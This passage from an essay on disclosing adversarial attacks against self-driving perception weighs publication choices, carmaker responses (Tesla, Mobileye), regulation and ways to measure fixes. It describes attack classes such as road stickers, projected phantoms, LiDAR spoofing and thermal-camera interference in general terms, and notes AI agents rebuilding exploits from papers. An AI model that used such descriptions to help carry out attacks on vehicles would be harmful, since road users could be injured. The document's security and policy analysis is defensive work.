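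Ethics sections usually discuss data hazards but rarely attention hazards. Yet a code repository that only a few dozen specialists visit may add less risk than a widely shared video of a car braking for no reason. The video may also persuade a company to act, as the publicity around the Jeep hack probably did. Bostrom's categories name the risks, but researchers still have to weigh them against the harm caused by ignorance.

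### Testing the reasons researchers give

In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues left out exploit code and any implementation detail that would make physical attacks easier to reproduce, which Bostrom would class as data. This was easy to withhold because the review introduced no new physical techniques and cites the papers that did. The review did publish ideas, in Bostrom's sense, by describing 12 attack routes that earlier researchers had overlooked. The group also planned to release code that demonstrates some of these routes on recorded driving data.

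The group argued that it had reduced the risk by emphasising what makes attacks impractical. Explaining why an attack fails helps engineers decide which attacks to worry about, but attackers can also use the explanation to learn which obstacle to remove. The group did this itself when it asked language models to suggest stronger attacks by removing the obstacles. Publishing still seems reasonable, because engineers can't prioritise attack routes they have never heard of and the demonstrations are far from a working attack on a car.

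Wang and colleagues released the full code for MIRAGE, the software that generates their attacks on online maps. They reasoned that the models they had attacked were open academic releases, so no single vendor was entitled to a notice period. This addresses whom to notify but doesn't show that releasing the code is safe, since a weakness common to many companies' products can do more harm than a weakness in one.

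Elsewhere in the paper, the group justifies assuming full access to the target model partly by noting that companies increasingly build production models on published designs. If commercial models are similar enough to make the attack realistic, some of the companies that use them are worth warning. (Two of the authors work at Qualcomm, which supplies driver-assistance technology, so at least one supplier had people who knew.)

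The group also defended the release by pointing out that the same mapping errors already occur in ordinary driving, for example near strong shadows. But MIRAGE gives an attacker some control over where the errors occur, which natural shadows don't.

A better reason for the release is that MIRAGE needs the internals of the model it attacks. A carmaker has these for its own model and can use the code to find failures before customers encounter them. An outsider usually has to rely on a transfer attack. When the group tried one, its altered images shifted another driving model's planned path by 0.54 metres on average, only slightly more than the 0.46 metres from a conventional attack. The code therefore seems more useful to defenders for now, although a company would lose this advantage if its model leaked.

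*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies vehicles that share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. A dishonest participant can send slightly false data that makes another vehicle misjudge where a nearby car is. In simulation, this caused needless braking on nine of 12 clear roads.

This group also considered the weakness a property of a whole design, not of one product, but it promised to work with the maintainers of OpenCOOD, the open-source framework it had used, before releasing any code. That is a better response to having no vendor to notify, because maintainers can correct the shared code and warn the projects that depend on it. However, the same version of the paper gives the address of a repository and lists the attack's source code among the repository's contents, so a reader can't tell whether the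 consultation had already taken place. The group could have settled this by stating when it contacted the maintainers and what they decided.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also defended the release by saying that they had targeted only simulated and research data, but this doesn't address how others might use the code. Their argument about timing is stronger. Vehicles do not yet share perception data in this way on a large scale, so designers can still change the systems before many people depend on them.

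The traffic-sign researchers did not name the car whose stop-sign function failed, but listed five models it could be. They described this as the minimum anonymity needed to protect the companies. It was also part of an agreement they made with the companies during disclosure.

An owner of one of the five models knows only that their car has a one-in-five chance of being the vulnerable one. Four other companies also fall under suspicion, including one whose car the group never tested. The paper also reports which sign functions each anonymous car has. Carmakers describe such functions in public manuals, so a determined reader may be able to narrow the list, and an attacker is more likely to try than an owner.

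The paper contains pictures of the altered signs, and the group said it would put its code and data online. Withholding the companies' names therefore protects their reputations more than their customers' safety. The companies may have cooperated only on the condition that they not be named, and their cooperation is valuable if it leads to a repair. An agreement to withhold the names only until a fixed date, or until an update became available, would have treated owners better.

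### What AI agents can rebuild from the text

Withholding code protects people only while attackers find it hard to write their own. Experts could always do so, as the traffic-sign study shows. A group that withholds its code also can't stop another group from publishing a substitute. Wang and colleagues rebuilt Lou and colleagues' roadside attack from its published description and included their version in their public release.

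AI is making such rebuilding easier for people with less expertise. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a test in which AI agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so these scores understate what they can do now.

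*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) is closer to the disclosure problem. It describes a system of AI agents that started from public vulnerability records and reproduced 428 of 841 software flaws, for less than three dollars each on average. Those flaws were in ordinary software, which an agent can install and attack on the same computer, whereas a perception attack also has to work on a road.

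The closest evidence for perception comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who gave language models the full text of papers on sensor attacks. The models had to map how each attack spreads through a vehicle's software, judge whether it was practical, and suggest stronger versions. About 65% to 70% of the maps had no structural errors. Where the researchers reported a figure for the suggested attacks, they typically judged 80% to 100% valid. But the models made only a handful of suggestions per paper, and the researchers used expert judgement to assess them instead of trying them. The models could analyse an attack from its description, but the study didn't test whether they could carry one out.

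Wang and colleagues used the AI tool Claude Code to complete, debug and reorganise code for their project, and reviewed the results themselves. This shows that such tools are already part of ordinary attack research. It isn't evidence that an AI agent can rebuild a perception attack alone, because they don't say whether Claude Code helped with the older attack.

Withholding attack code protects less as AI agents improve, because they make the code easier to rebuild. Let s be the chance that a motivated person without the code can rebuild it. Releasing the code raises that person's chance of being able to run the attack to roughly 1, so it multiplies the number of people who can run it by about 1/s. To use two invented values, release multiplies that number by 20 if s is 5%, but only doubles it if AI agents raise s to 50%.

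Withholding an attack also does less harm to honest researchers, who can use the same agents to rebuild it. They mainly lose the ability to settle disputes about the original result, because a rebuilt attack may differ from the original in ways nobody notices.

The text of a paper needs as much care as the code. If the paper lists every setting, a capable coding agent may need little else to recreate the withheld program. The physical work is becoming easier more slowly, because no coding agent can work out by reasoning alone how a printed colour will look to a particular car's camera at dusk. Details that people can learn only through trial and error on real equipment are likely to stay worth withholding for longer than code.

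### Courses between full release and secrecy

A research group can offer its code on request, which lets it ask who wants the code and why, and contact the recipients later if something goes wrong. These offers often go unfulfilled. In a 2022 study, Gabelica and colleagues wrote to researchers who had offered, in 1,792 biomedical papers, to share their data on request, and received data for only 6.8% of the papers. Researchers change jobs and stop answering old email. A university or a coordinator would keep the code more reliably than one doctoral student, but someone would have to pay for the work.

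Delaying the release of attack code makes sense when a company can fix the flaw. Once most cars have the update, other companies can use the code to test their own products against the attack. A six-month delay does little to protect drivers when the flaw is in a sensor that will stay on the road for ten years. Researchers who delay release should state the release date in the paper, since an open-ended promise is easy to forget.

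Giving the code to vetted teams can serve most of the purposes of publishing it, at lower risk. The evaluation that NDSS offers does this in a limited way. A few people check that the code works but do not keep it, which confirms the result but does not help anyone build a defence. Affected companies and established security laboratories could keep a copy for longer. But someone has to choose the teams, and will tend to favour well-known institutions over a small company or a researcher in a country without contacts in the field. Vetting also offers less protection as more teams receive the code.

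Researchers can also publish test data without publishing the means of attack. For LiDAR spoofing, they could release sensor data recorded during an attack. Engineers can run their detection software on these recordings, while an attacker still lacks the equipment that produced the false signals. This works poorly for printed patterns, because the pattern is visible in every useful image. A fixed set of recordings also becomes less useful as a test once developers have trained their model on it, because a good score may then show only that the model handles those examples.

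Some groups publish an attack only together with a defence. Zhang, Zhang and Mao published theirs with PoseGuard, a defence that checks for suspicious data about the objects that matter most to the vehicle's next move. Their ethics section gives its detection rate as 58% to 99%, but that range excludes their tests of sustained attacks on real-world recordings, where the rate was 49% to 53%.

PoseGuard was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest data. Shared perception updates at least ten times a second, so a vehicle that checked one object at each update would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. No carmaker could let the vehicle brake or ignore its neighbours that often. PoseGuard detected far more than the existing defences and is a useful starting point for engineers, but it does not offset the risk of releasing the attack in the way a finished repair would. Requiring every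 attack paper to include a defence would probably produce many weak defences, because a group with a publication deadline would write whatever satisfied the rule.

Of these options, the best default for code that works against cars on sale is probably to release it only to affected companies and a few independent laboratories, and to set a date for reviewing the decision. Code that works only on an academic model can usually be public from the start.

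### Applying the list to an invented finding

Suppose a university group finds that a printed pattern on the back of a lorry makes a driver-assistance system overestimate the distance to the lorry. On a test track with a soft dummy in place of the lorry, the car braked too late in 12 of 20 runs with the pattern and in none of 20 without it. Checking the camera's estimate against radar reduced the failures to three in 20.

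The group reported the attack six months ago. The carmaker has begun to distribute an update, but two other companies that use the same supplier's software need more time.

| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That the weakness exists | Publish | Drivers can leave a larger gap, and other companies can test their cars |
| Class of system affected | Publish: systems that judge distance by camera without checking it against radar | Engineers elsewhere can tell whether to investigate |
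| Physical principle | Publish in general terms | Engineers need to know that the distance estimate is wrong, but not which visual features distort it most |
| Conditions for success | Publish the number of runs, the light and the range of speeds; omit what made the pattern work better | Readers need the limits to judge the claim, while advice on improving the pattern mainly saves an attacker time |
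| Named products | Name the car that has an update, with the affected versions; name the other two on an agreed date | Owners of the first car can install the update, and the date prevents indefinite secrecy about the others |
| Attack-generating code | Give it to the supplier, the three carmakers and two independent laboratories; review this after a year | The code could refit the pattern to the updated software and undo the repair |
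| Finished pattern | Withhold it, and obscure it in photographs and video | Anyone with access to a large printer could use it against cars without the update |
| Equipment design | Omit the printing details | No defender needs them |
| The defence | Publish it with its code, its three failures and its rate of false alarms | Other companies can try it at once, and the failures show that it is a mitigation |

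The decision about names carries a risk, because people in the industry may know who supplies the first carmaker and guess which other cars are affected. The group should warn the two other companies before publishing, so that they can prepare an answer for their customers.

Withholding the code is the hardest decision to defend, because outsiders cannot fully check the result without it. The group can help them by publishing the measured distances and braking times from all 40 runs, which reveal nothing about the pattern. If someone else publishes a working version of the attack before the year is over, withholding the original code no longer protects many people. The group should then release the code early so that every company can test against the attack already in circulation.

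## Acting on a report and checking whether it made vehicles safer

Researchers choose what to publish, but only companies can change the vehicles. Outsiders usually learn little about how a company decides what to do with a report, and even less about whether its response made vehicles safer.

### From receipt to reply

The invented finding in the previous section was a printed pattern on a lorry that makes a car overestimate the distance to it. A carmaker that receives this report first has to decide who will handle it. ISO/SAE 21434, the main engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers attacks on a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but perform poorly in some situations, such as a camera facing a low sun, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. The lorry pattern is a deliberate attack that exploits an ordinary limitation of cameras, so the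 teams working under each standard could reasonably pass the report to each other. One person should be responsible for it until the case closes, working with engineers from both teams.

The engineers then try to reproduce the attack on the production system. They can run the researchers' recordings through each software version in use before they test a car on a track. If the attack fails, the car may still be vulnerable. In the 2019 LiDAR study, the published spoofing method failed against Apollo until the researchers adapted it. Before closing the case, the company should therefore ask the finder to check its test.

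If the attack works, the company estimates how severe and how likely the harm is. ISO/SAE 21434 combines a rating for impact with a rating for how feasible the attack is. One of its methods scores feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Once somebody publishes a finished pattern, an attacker needs much less time and expertise, so the company should rate how feasible the attack will be after publication.

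An estimate that counts only deliberate attacks can also be too low. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two images. Repeated patterns make the software match the wrong parts. A striped fence can cause the same error by accident, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, calls it a safety problem as well.

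The company then chooses a response, or several.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The model misinterprets accurate data | A new pattern may defeat it, and the model may get worse at something else |
| Change the signal processing | The error arises before the model receives the data | The change may depend on a supplier |
| Compare sensors | The attack deceives one sensor and leaves others unaffected | The car may ignore a real object that one sensor misses |
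| Redesign the sensor | The sensor accepts false signals | Cars already sold keep the old part |
| Limit where or when the function operates | The danger is confined to certain roads, speeds or weather | Drivers lose a useful function |
| Recall the vehicles | The weakness is a safety defect | The company still needs one of the other remedies to install |

Rampazzi's team preferred to change the processing. It changed conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong distance. It also modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of only training them on more examples. This approach makes sense when many models share a weakness, because the same idea can protect all of them. The team tested its defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement gives no success rates and doesn't mention any company adopting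 them.

Before releasing a change, the company should test it against the original attack, an attack adapted to the new software, and in ordinary driving. A robotaxi operator can then update a few cars and watch for unexplained braking before updating the rest. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a carmaker must also check whether the update affects the vehicle's official approval.

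The reply to the finder should state which versions were vulnerable, what the company changed and which attacks still work against the new version. If the company decides to do nothing, the reply should explain why, so that the finder can correct any misunderstanding.

### How a defence can make a car less safe

Comparing sensors looks like an obvious defence against false detections, but it can make a car miss real people. Suppose a camera detects 99% of pedestrians, a radar detects 95%, and their mistakes are independent (invented figures). If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses

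0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of pedestrians.

If it brakes only when both agree, it misses

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%,

about 120 times as many. False alarms change in the opposite direction. If each sensor reports a nonexistent pedestrian 0.1% of the time, the first rule gives a false alarm about 0.2% of the time and the second only 0.0001%.

The rule also determines which attack is easier. If either sensor can trigger braking, an attacker can create a phantom by deceiving one sensor but has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian. If both must agree, deceiving one is enough to hide a pedestrian. With three sensors and a majority vote, either attack requires deceiving two, although fog can impair a camera and a LiDAR at the same time.

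A defence can also check a single sensor's detections for signs of deception. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues deceived driver-assistance systems with projected images, or "phantoms", and then proposed a filter to detect them in *Phantom of the ADAS*. Four small neural networks assess an object's light, context, surface and depth, and the software combines their results to decide whether the object is real. In their tests, the filter recognised 99.4% of the phantoms and never rejected a real object.

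The second result matters more for safety because when the filter wrongly flags a real object as fake, the car ignores a real pedestrian or sign. If a filter makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 10,000 tests without a mistake, the filter could still be wrong about roughly one in every 3,300 real objects, and a fleet of cars encounters that many very quickly.

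Attacks are also so rare that most alarms will be false. If an attacker targets one trip in a million, and a detector raises a false alarm on one trip in a thousand, the fleet gets about 1,000 false alarms for each attack. A car that stopped abruptly at every alarm would be more dangerous than the attacks, so slowing gently is a better response to weak evidence.

Some defences that compare two position estimates have smaller side effects. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that makes a vehicle misjudge its position by adding false points to its LiDAR data. The defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with one calculated from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser cannot affect. Nagata and colleagues report that it detects spoofing accurately and reduces the position error. But small errors in motion sensors add up over time, so engineers have to set a limit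 on the difference between the two estimates that tolerates normal drift and still catches a slow attack.

### Tesla's reply to Keen Security Lab

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) presents three findings and prints Tesla's answer to each.

The lab triggered the car's automatic wipers by showing it a specially designed image. Tesla replied that no driver would encounter the researchers' setup, a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that a driver could always control the wipers manually. This reply is reasonable because the attack was impractical and its effect was minor.

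The second finding was more serious because the road stickers led a car on Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Tesla relied on the driver to take over and did not announce a change to the lane software.

In the third demonstration, the lab broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability before the lab reported this research. The lab says it used a 2018 software version. It also says that Tesla had fixed an intrusion it presented in 2018 immediately after learning of it. Both accounts could be true, because the lab had sent Tesla several reports over the years, but readers would need the date of each report to be sure.

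Tesla's claim of a repair therefore applied to the computer intrusion, not the stickers. A summary in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* says Tesla had either fixed the problems or considered them artificial manipulations of the environment. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Tesla had fixed all the problems.

Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that the altered road was more like a booby trap than a software bug, and that deciding how much of this a carmaker should guard against would be extremely difficult. Human drivers would also follow false lane markings if they were convincing enough. A fair test is whether the change would mislead an attentive person, and a few stickers at a junction probably would not. Dans still thought the findings might merit some action by Tesla. The lab stood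 by its conclusions and hoped manufacturers would pay attention to the possible defects.

Tesla's refusal doesn't seem to reflect a low opinion of the researchers. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post. The same lab, Keen Security Lab, had reported the intrusion that Tesla quickly repaired in 2016. The lab writes that Tesla also introduced code signing, which lets a car check that software comes from an approved source. The different responses suggest that the type of weakness mattered more than who had found it, although the lane problem was probably also harder to fix.

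### Mobileye, Tesla and the projected pedestrian

Nassi and Mirsky's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected a picture of a person onto the road, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. They also projected a road sign that made a Mobileye device show the driver the wrong speed limit. They emailed both companies from early May to October 2019 and published the work in 2020.

Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports Mobileye's and Tesla's responses as the researchers relayed them, because neither company had replied to Threatpost by publication. Mobileye said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", and that its device had detected an image of a street sign, as it was supposed to. Tesla declined to comment on the findings because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to turn on an experimental stop-sign function.

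Mobileye described what happened correctly. Nobody had broken into the device, and Nassi and colleagues themselves write that phantoms "are definitely not bugs". They blame detection models that have not been trained to distinguish real objects from pictures of them. The two sides disagreed about whether Mobileye had something to repair. Under CERT/CC's definition from the first section, a design decision can also be a vulnerability, so a device can work as designed and still need changing.

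Tesla's objection was fair for the stop-sign test, because a researcher who turns on unfinished software is no longer testing what customers use. But the researchers said that turning it on did not affect the car's braking for the projected pedestrian, or another test in which projected lane markings made the car steer towards oncoming traffic. They left the stop-sign test out of their paper. According to Threatpost, they also said that Tesla had since removed the experimental code, which did not address the other two results.

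In October 2020 the group showed that a stop sign briefly inserted into a video on a roadside screen could make a Tesla stop, even though the car had a newer Autopilot computer than the one tested earlier. Ben-Gurion University's repost of the Wired article *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* quotes an email in which Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was only for "a fully attentive driver". Mirsky answered that people do not pay full attention while using it, so Tesla should reduce the danger whatever its warnings say.

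Charlie Miller, who had helped hack the Jeep in 2015 and now worked on security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that LiDAR would not have been susceptible. A LiDAR measures distance, so changing the picture on a billboard does not affect it. The researchers had not tested a vehicle with LiDAR. Miller's argument is convincing for the pedestrian, because a LiDAR would detect nothing standing there. It is weaker for road signs, because real signs are flat too and a LiDAR cannot read them, so the car's software would have to estimate whether a real sign is likely to be in that place.

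Nassi thought that Tesla had chosen to be "better safe than sorry" by trusting the camera alone. He said that a system that ignored everything the other sensors did not confirm would probably have some accidents. This is the trade-off calculated above, and it is a better defence than the one Tesla offered. A company could reasonably decide that missed pedestrians are worse than occasional phantom braking. It could also publish how often each happens, so that others can judge the decision.

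### A thermal-camera study with an author from Toyota

Companies have rarely replied publicly to perception research since the start of 2025. Mobileye told a journalist that misleading signs were not an issue for its system. Most other studies from this period mention no company reply.

*The Heat is On*, a 2026 NDSS Symposium paper by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, is one of the more promising examples of cooperation. One of its six authors, Michael Clifford, works at Toyota InfoTech Labs, which also gave the project unrestricted research funds. Other funders included the American government and Japanese research agencies.

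Thermal cameras detect heat, which helps a car find people in darkness or fog. The cameras' software adjusts the contrast of each image and recalibrates the sensor every few minutes. Researchers found that a heat source invisible to people could make a pedestrian fade from the image. It could also make a false shape appear minutes after the source was gone, or produce a reflection in the lens that the software misidentified as a person.

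The researchers mounted three cameras on a car and drove towards a pedestrian at 40 km/h. With one camera, all three detection models missed the pedestrian every time. With the second, they missed the pedestrian 93% to 100% of the time, and with the third, 43% to 78%. A later survey, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), summarises the road tests by their highest figures, so its readers can't see that the third camera performed better.

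The group also built three defences:

- The first leaves out extreme heat peaks when it adjusts the contrast. In tests with a stationary pedestrian at four distances, it brought the detection rate to between 96% and 100%. The group had tested the attack on a moving car, which is harder.
- The second stops recalibrating parts of the image whose correction has risen continuously for a suspiciously long time. A person standing still might set it off, so the group had a pedestrian stand in view for five minutes. The defence paused recalibration for only 3.6 seconds, and the detection model remained 92% confident.
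- The third dims the part of the image where a very hot object would produce a reflection. It removed every false reflection in the tests. A hot exhaust pipe could trigger it too, and the paper reports no test with a real pedestrian standing in the dimmed area.

The group also considered simpler remedies. A lens hood would reduce reflections but narrow the camera's view. LiDAR and radar could check the thermal image, but LiDAR performs worse in fog, one of the conditions in which a thermal camera is most useful.

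One author was at Toyota InfoTech Labs, so at least one person connected to a carmaker understood the problem before publication. This doesn't show that any Toyota vehicle has the weakness, or that Toyota has changed any of its vehicles. Bhupathiraju and colleagues reported their findings to the camera vendors and were still waiting for a response when they wrote the paper. They name Zoox, Nuro and Waymo's trucking project among those that have added thermal cameras to their vehicles, but don't say whether they notified any of them.

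### Did disclosure change LiDAR?

LiDAR has the longest public record of attacks followed by changes in design. Shin and colleagues spoofed a Velodyne VLP-16 in 2017, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* used the same sensor in 2020. Newer sensors have the varied timing and marked pulses described in the first section. To place a phantom object at a certain distance, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire, and irregular timing makes this much harder.

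In 2024 Takami Sato's team at UC Irvine and Keio University tested nine commercial LiDARs. According to Bell, who described the study for the university, the team could inject fake objects of its choice only into first-generation sensors, but it could still make newer ones miss real cars. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* quotes the team's conclusion that the new features "may not be as effective as expected".

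Hiding an object from a LiDAR sensor takes less precision than faking one, because an attacker only has to make the sensor lose the real reflection. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes an attack published in 2023 that exploited a noise filter. LiDARs discard reflections that seem to come from very close by, since these are usually noise, and the attackers' signals made the sensor discard reflections from real pedestrians too. The researchers recommended updates to the sensors and the software that interprets their data, but the article reports no response from a manufacturer.

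*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) studies attacks that flood the receiver until the point cloud is almost random. It cites earlier research showing that existing mitigations do not reliably stop the car from missing pedestrians. Its own defence is designed to rebuild the scene from a fuller record of the returning light, because the finished point cloud no longer contains enough information.

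Phantoms are therefore much harder to create on newer sensors, but attackers can still hide real objects. The order of events suggests that disclosure helped. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes that Shin and colleagues had already proposed sending pulses in random directions and varying their shape, so the idea was public before the sensors that Sato's team tested in 2024 came out.

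But LiDAR makers also had a reason unrelated to attacks to add irregular timing and marked pulses. Both features reduce the interference that occurs when one car's sensor accidentally picks up another's pulses, and a maker could have added them for that reason alone. Sato said that newer sensors use them "to combat this line of attack", but he had not designed the features and was describing what they do, not why makers added them. Sensors also take years to develop, so a feature that reached the market soon after a paper may have been planned before the paper appeared.

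Dated design records or a public statement from the manufacturer could settle whether a report led to a change. Researchers could also compare companies that received a private report with similar companies that did not, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that the 2024 study was useful because it showed buyers which protection the new features give and which they don't, whatever had led to the features.

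### What manufacturers have to do

UN Regulation 155 is the most important binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom also take part in the UN system, but the United States does not.

A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must monitor attacks and vulnerabilities and, if one needs a response, mitigate it within a reasonable time. It must also report to the approval authority at least once a year, but it doesn't have to publish these reports or answer the person who found a vulnerability.

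The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes false satellite-positioning signals and tampering with the information a sensor collects, though its example of such tampering is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't name altered road signs or LiDAR spoofing, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the regulation very probably covers LiDAR spoofing. A sticker on a sign is less certain, because it sends no false signal and the camera records it accurately. The safer reading is that the regulation covers stickers too, since they threaten a function that depends on electronic components.

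ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is voluntary, although many manufacturers use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. Companies that follow it must monitor for new weaknesses, analyse them and record how they treat the risk, which they may avoid, reduce, share with others or accept. The standard covers perception attacks because the camera, LiDAR and software are all part of the vehicle's electronics. It doesn't require any particular defence, so a company could follow every step and still accept the risk of phantom braking.

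In the United States, the road-safety agency's cybersecurity guidance mentions perception attacks but is voluntary, while the law on safety defects is binding. That law covers any defect in a vehicle's design or performance that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, and the agency can act before a crash happens. In a 2016 bulletin, the agency said it would judge a vulnerability nobody had yet exploited by factors such as the expertise, equipment and opportunity an attacker needs. A vulnerability to a perception attack can therefore count as a defect if the attack is dangerous and easy enough. No recall over such an attack seems to be on the public record.

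The same bulletin weakens the argument that a driver can always take over, because it warned that a system might pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to allow for a distracted driver in foreseeable situations. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because their controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive while they used Autopilot's steering function. The recall had nothing to do with attackers, and Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis. But a company that responds to a report by saying the driver can take over should expect the agency to ask how attentive its drivers are.

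Two recent EU laws that seem relevant to perception attacks largely exclude cars. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to have a policy for coordinated disclosure and, since September 2026, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. It excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, including components designed for cars. The Act may therefore cover a LiDAR sold for warehouse robots but not a similar one made for cars.

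The EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to resist adversarial examples, but this requirement doesn't apply directly to AI in cars. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. For now, a researcher who wants a European carmaker to act on a perception attack must rely mainly on Regulation 155 and general type-approval law, which requires a manufacturer to act if its vehicle presents a serious risk.

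### Measuring the result

A company that says it has "addressed" a report has given the public almost nothing to check. Four measurements would be more informative.

In an independent retest, someone outside the company repeats the attack on the old and new versions and tries an attack adapted to the new one. To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 failed attempts in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

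The 2024 LiDAR study comes close to such a retest because it tried an old type of attack on sensors with new protections. The Ben-Gurion group also repeated its own work on Tesla's newer computer and found that phantoms still worked. But that test was not independent, and Tesla had not claimed to have fixed the problem. No one seems to have published an independent test of a named car before and after a repair to its perception system.

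**Share of the fleet updated.** A repair helps only the vehicles that receive it. If u is the share of vehicles with the update and e is the share of successful attacks that the update prevents, the remaining exposure is

1 − u × e.

If 70% of cars receive an update that prevents 80% of attacks, 44% of the original exposure remains. American manufacturers must tell the road-safety agency every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 driverless cars after a software fault, not an attack, caused one to hit a utility pole. It installed new software across the fleet at its own depots. No such repair figures seem to exist for a perception vulnerability, partly because companies have not handled one as a recall.

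**Time to mitigation** should run from the day the company receives the report to the day a stated share of the fleet, such as 90%, has the mitigation. Measuring only to the release date would favour companies whose customers never install updates. The repair times given earlier for Tesla and General Motors were for computer intrusions. For perception attacks, the published studies give the dates of some reports but not of any repair.

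In its 2019 reply, Tesla made a rare public statement about misuse after publication, saying that in many years it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. It didn't explain how it had looked for such cases, or whether it could have distinguished an attack from an ordinary error. The statement would be more useful if it included the number of vehicles and kilometres examined, and the share of staged attacks that the same search detected.

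Companies could improve all four measurements without revealing an attack. For the lorry pattern, a notice might read:

> A university retested our update and found that the pattern worked in 1 of 60 runs, compared with 12 of 20 before. We received the report on 3 March and released the update on 21 July. By 20 October, 83% of affected cars had it. We searched recordings from 40,000 cars and found no attacks. The same search found 17 of the 20 attacks we staged on a test track.

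On these figures, the update prevents about 97% of otherwise successful attacks on cars that have it. Roughly a fifth of the original exposure remains, mostly in cars without the update, so the company's next task would be to reach their owners.
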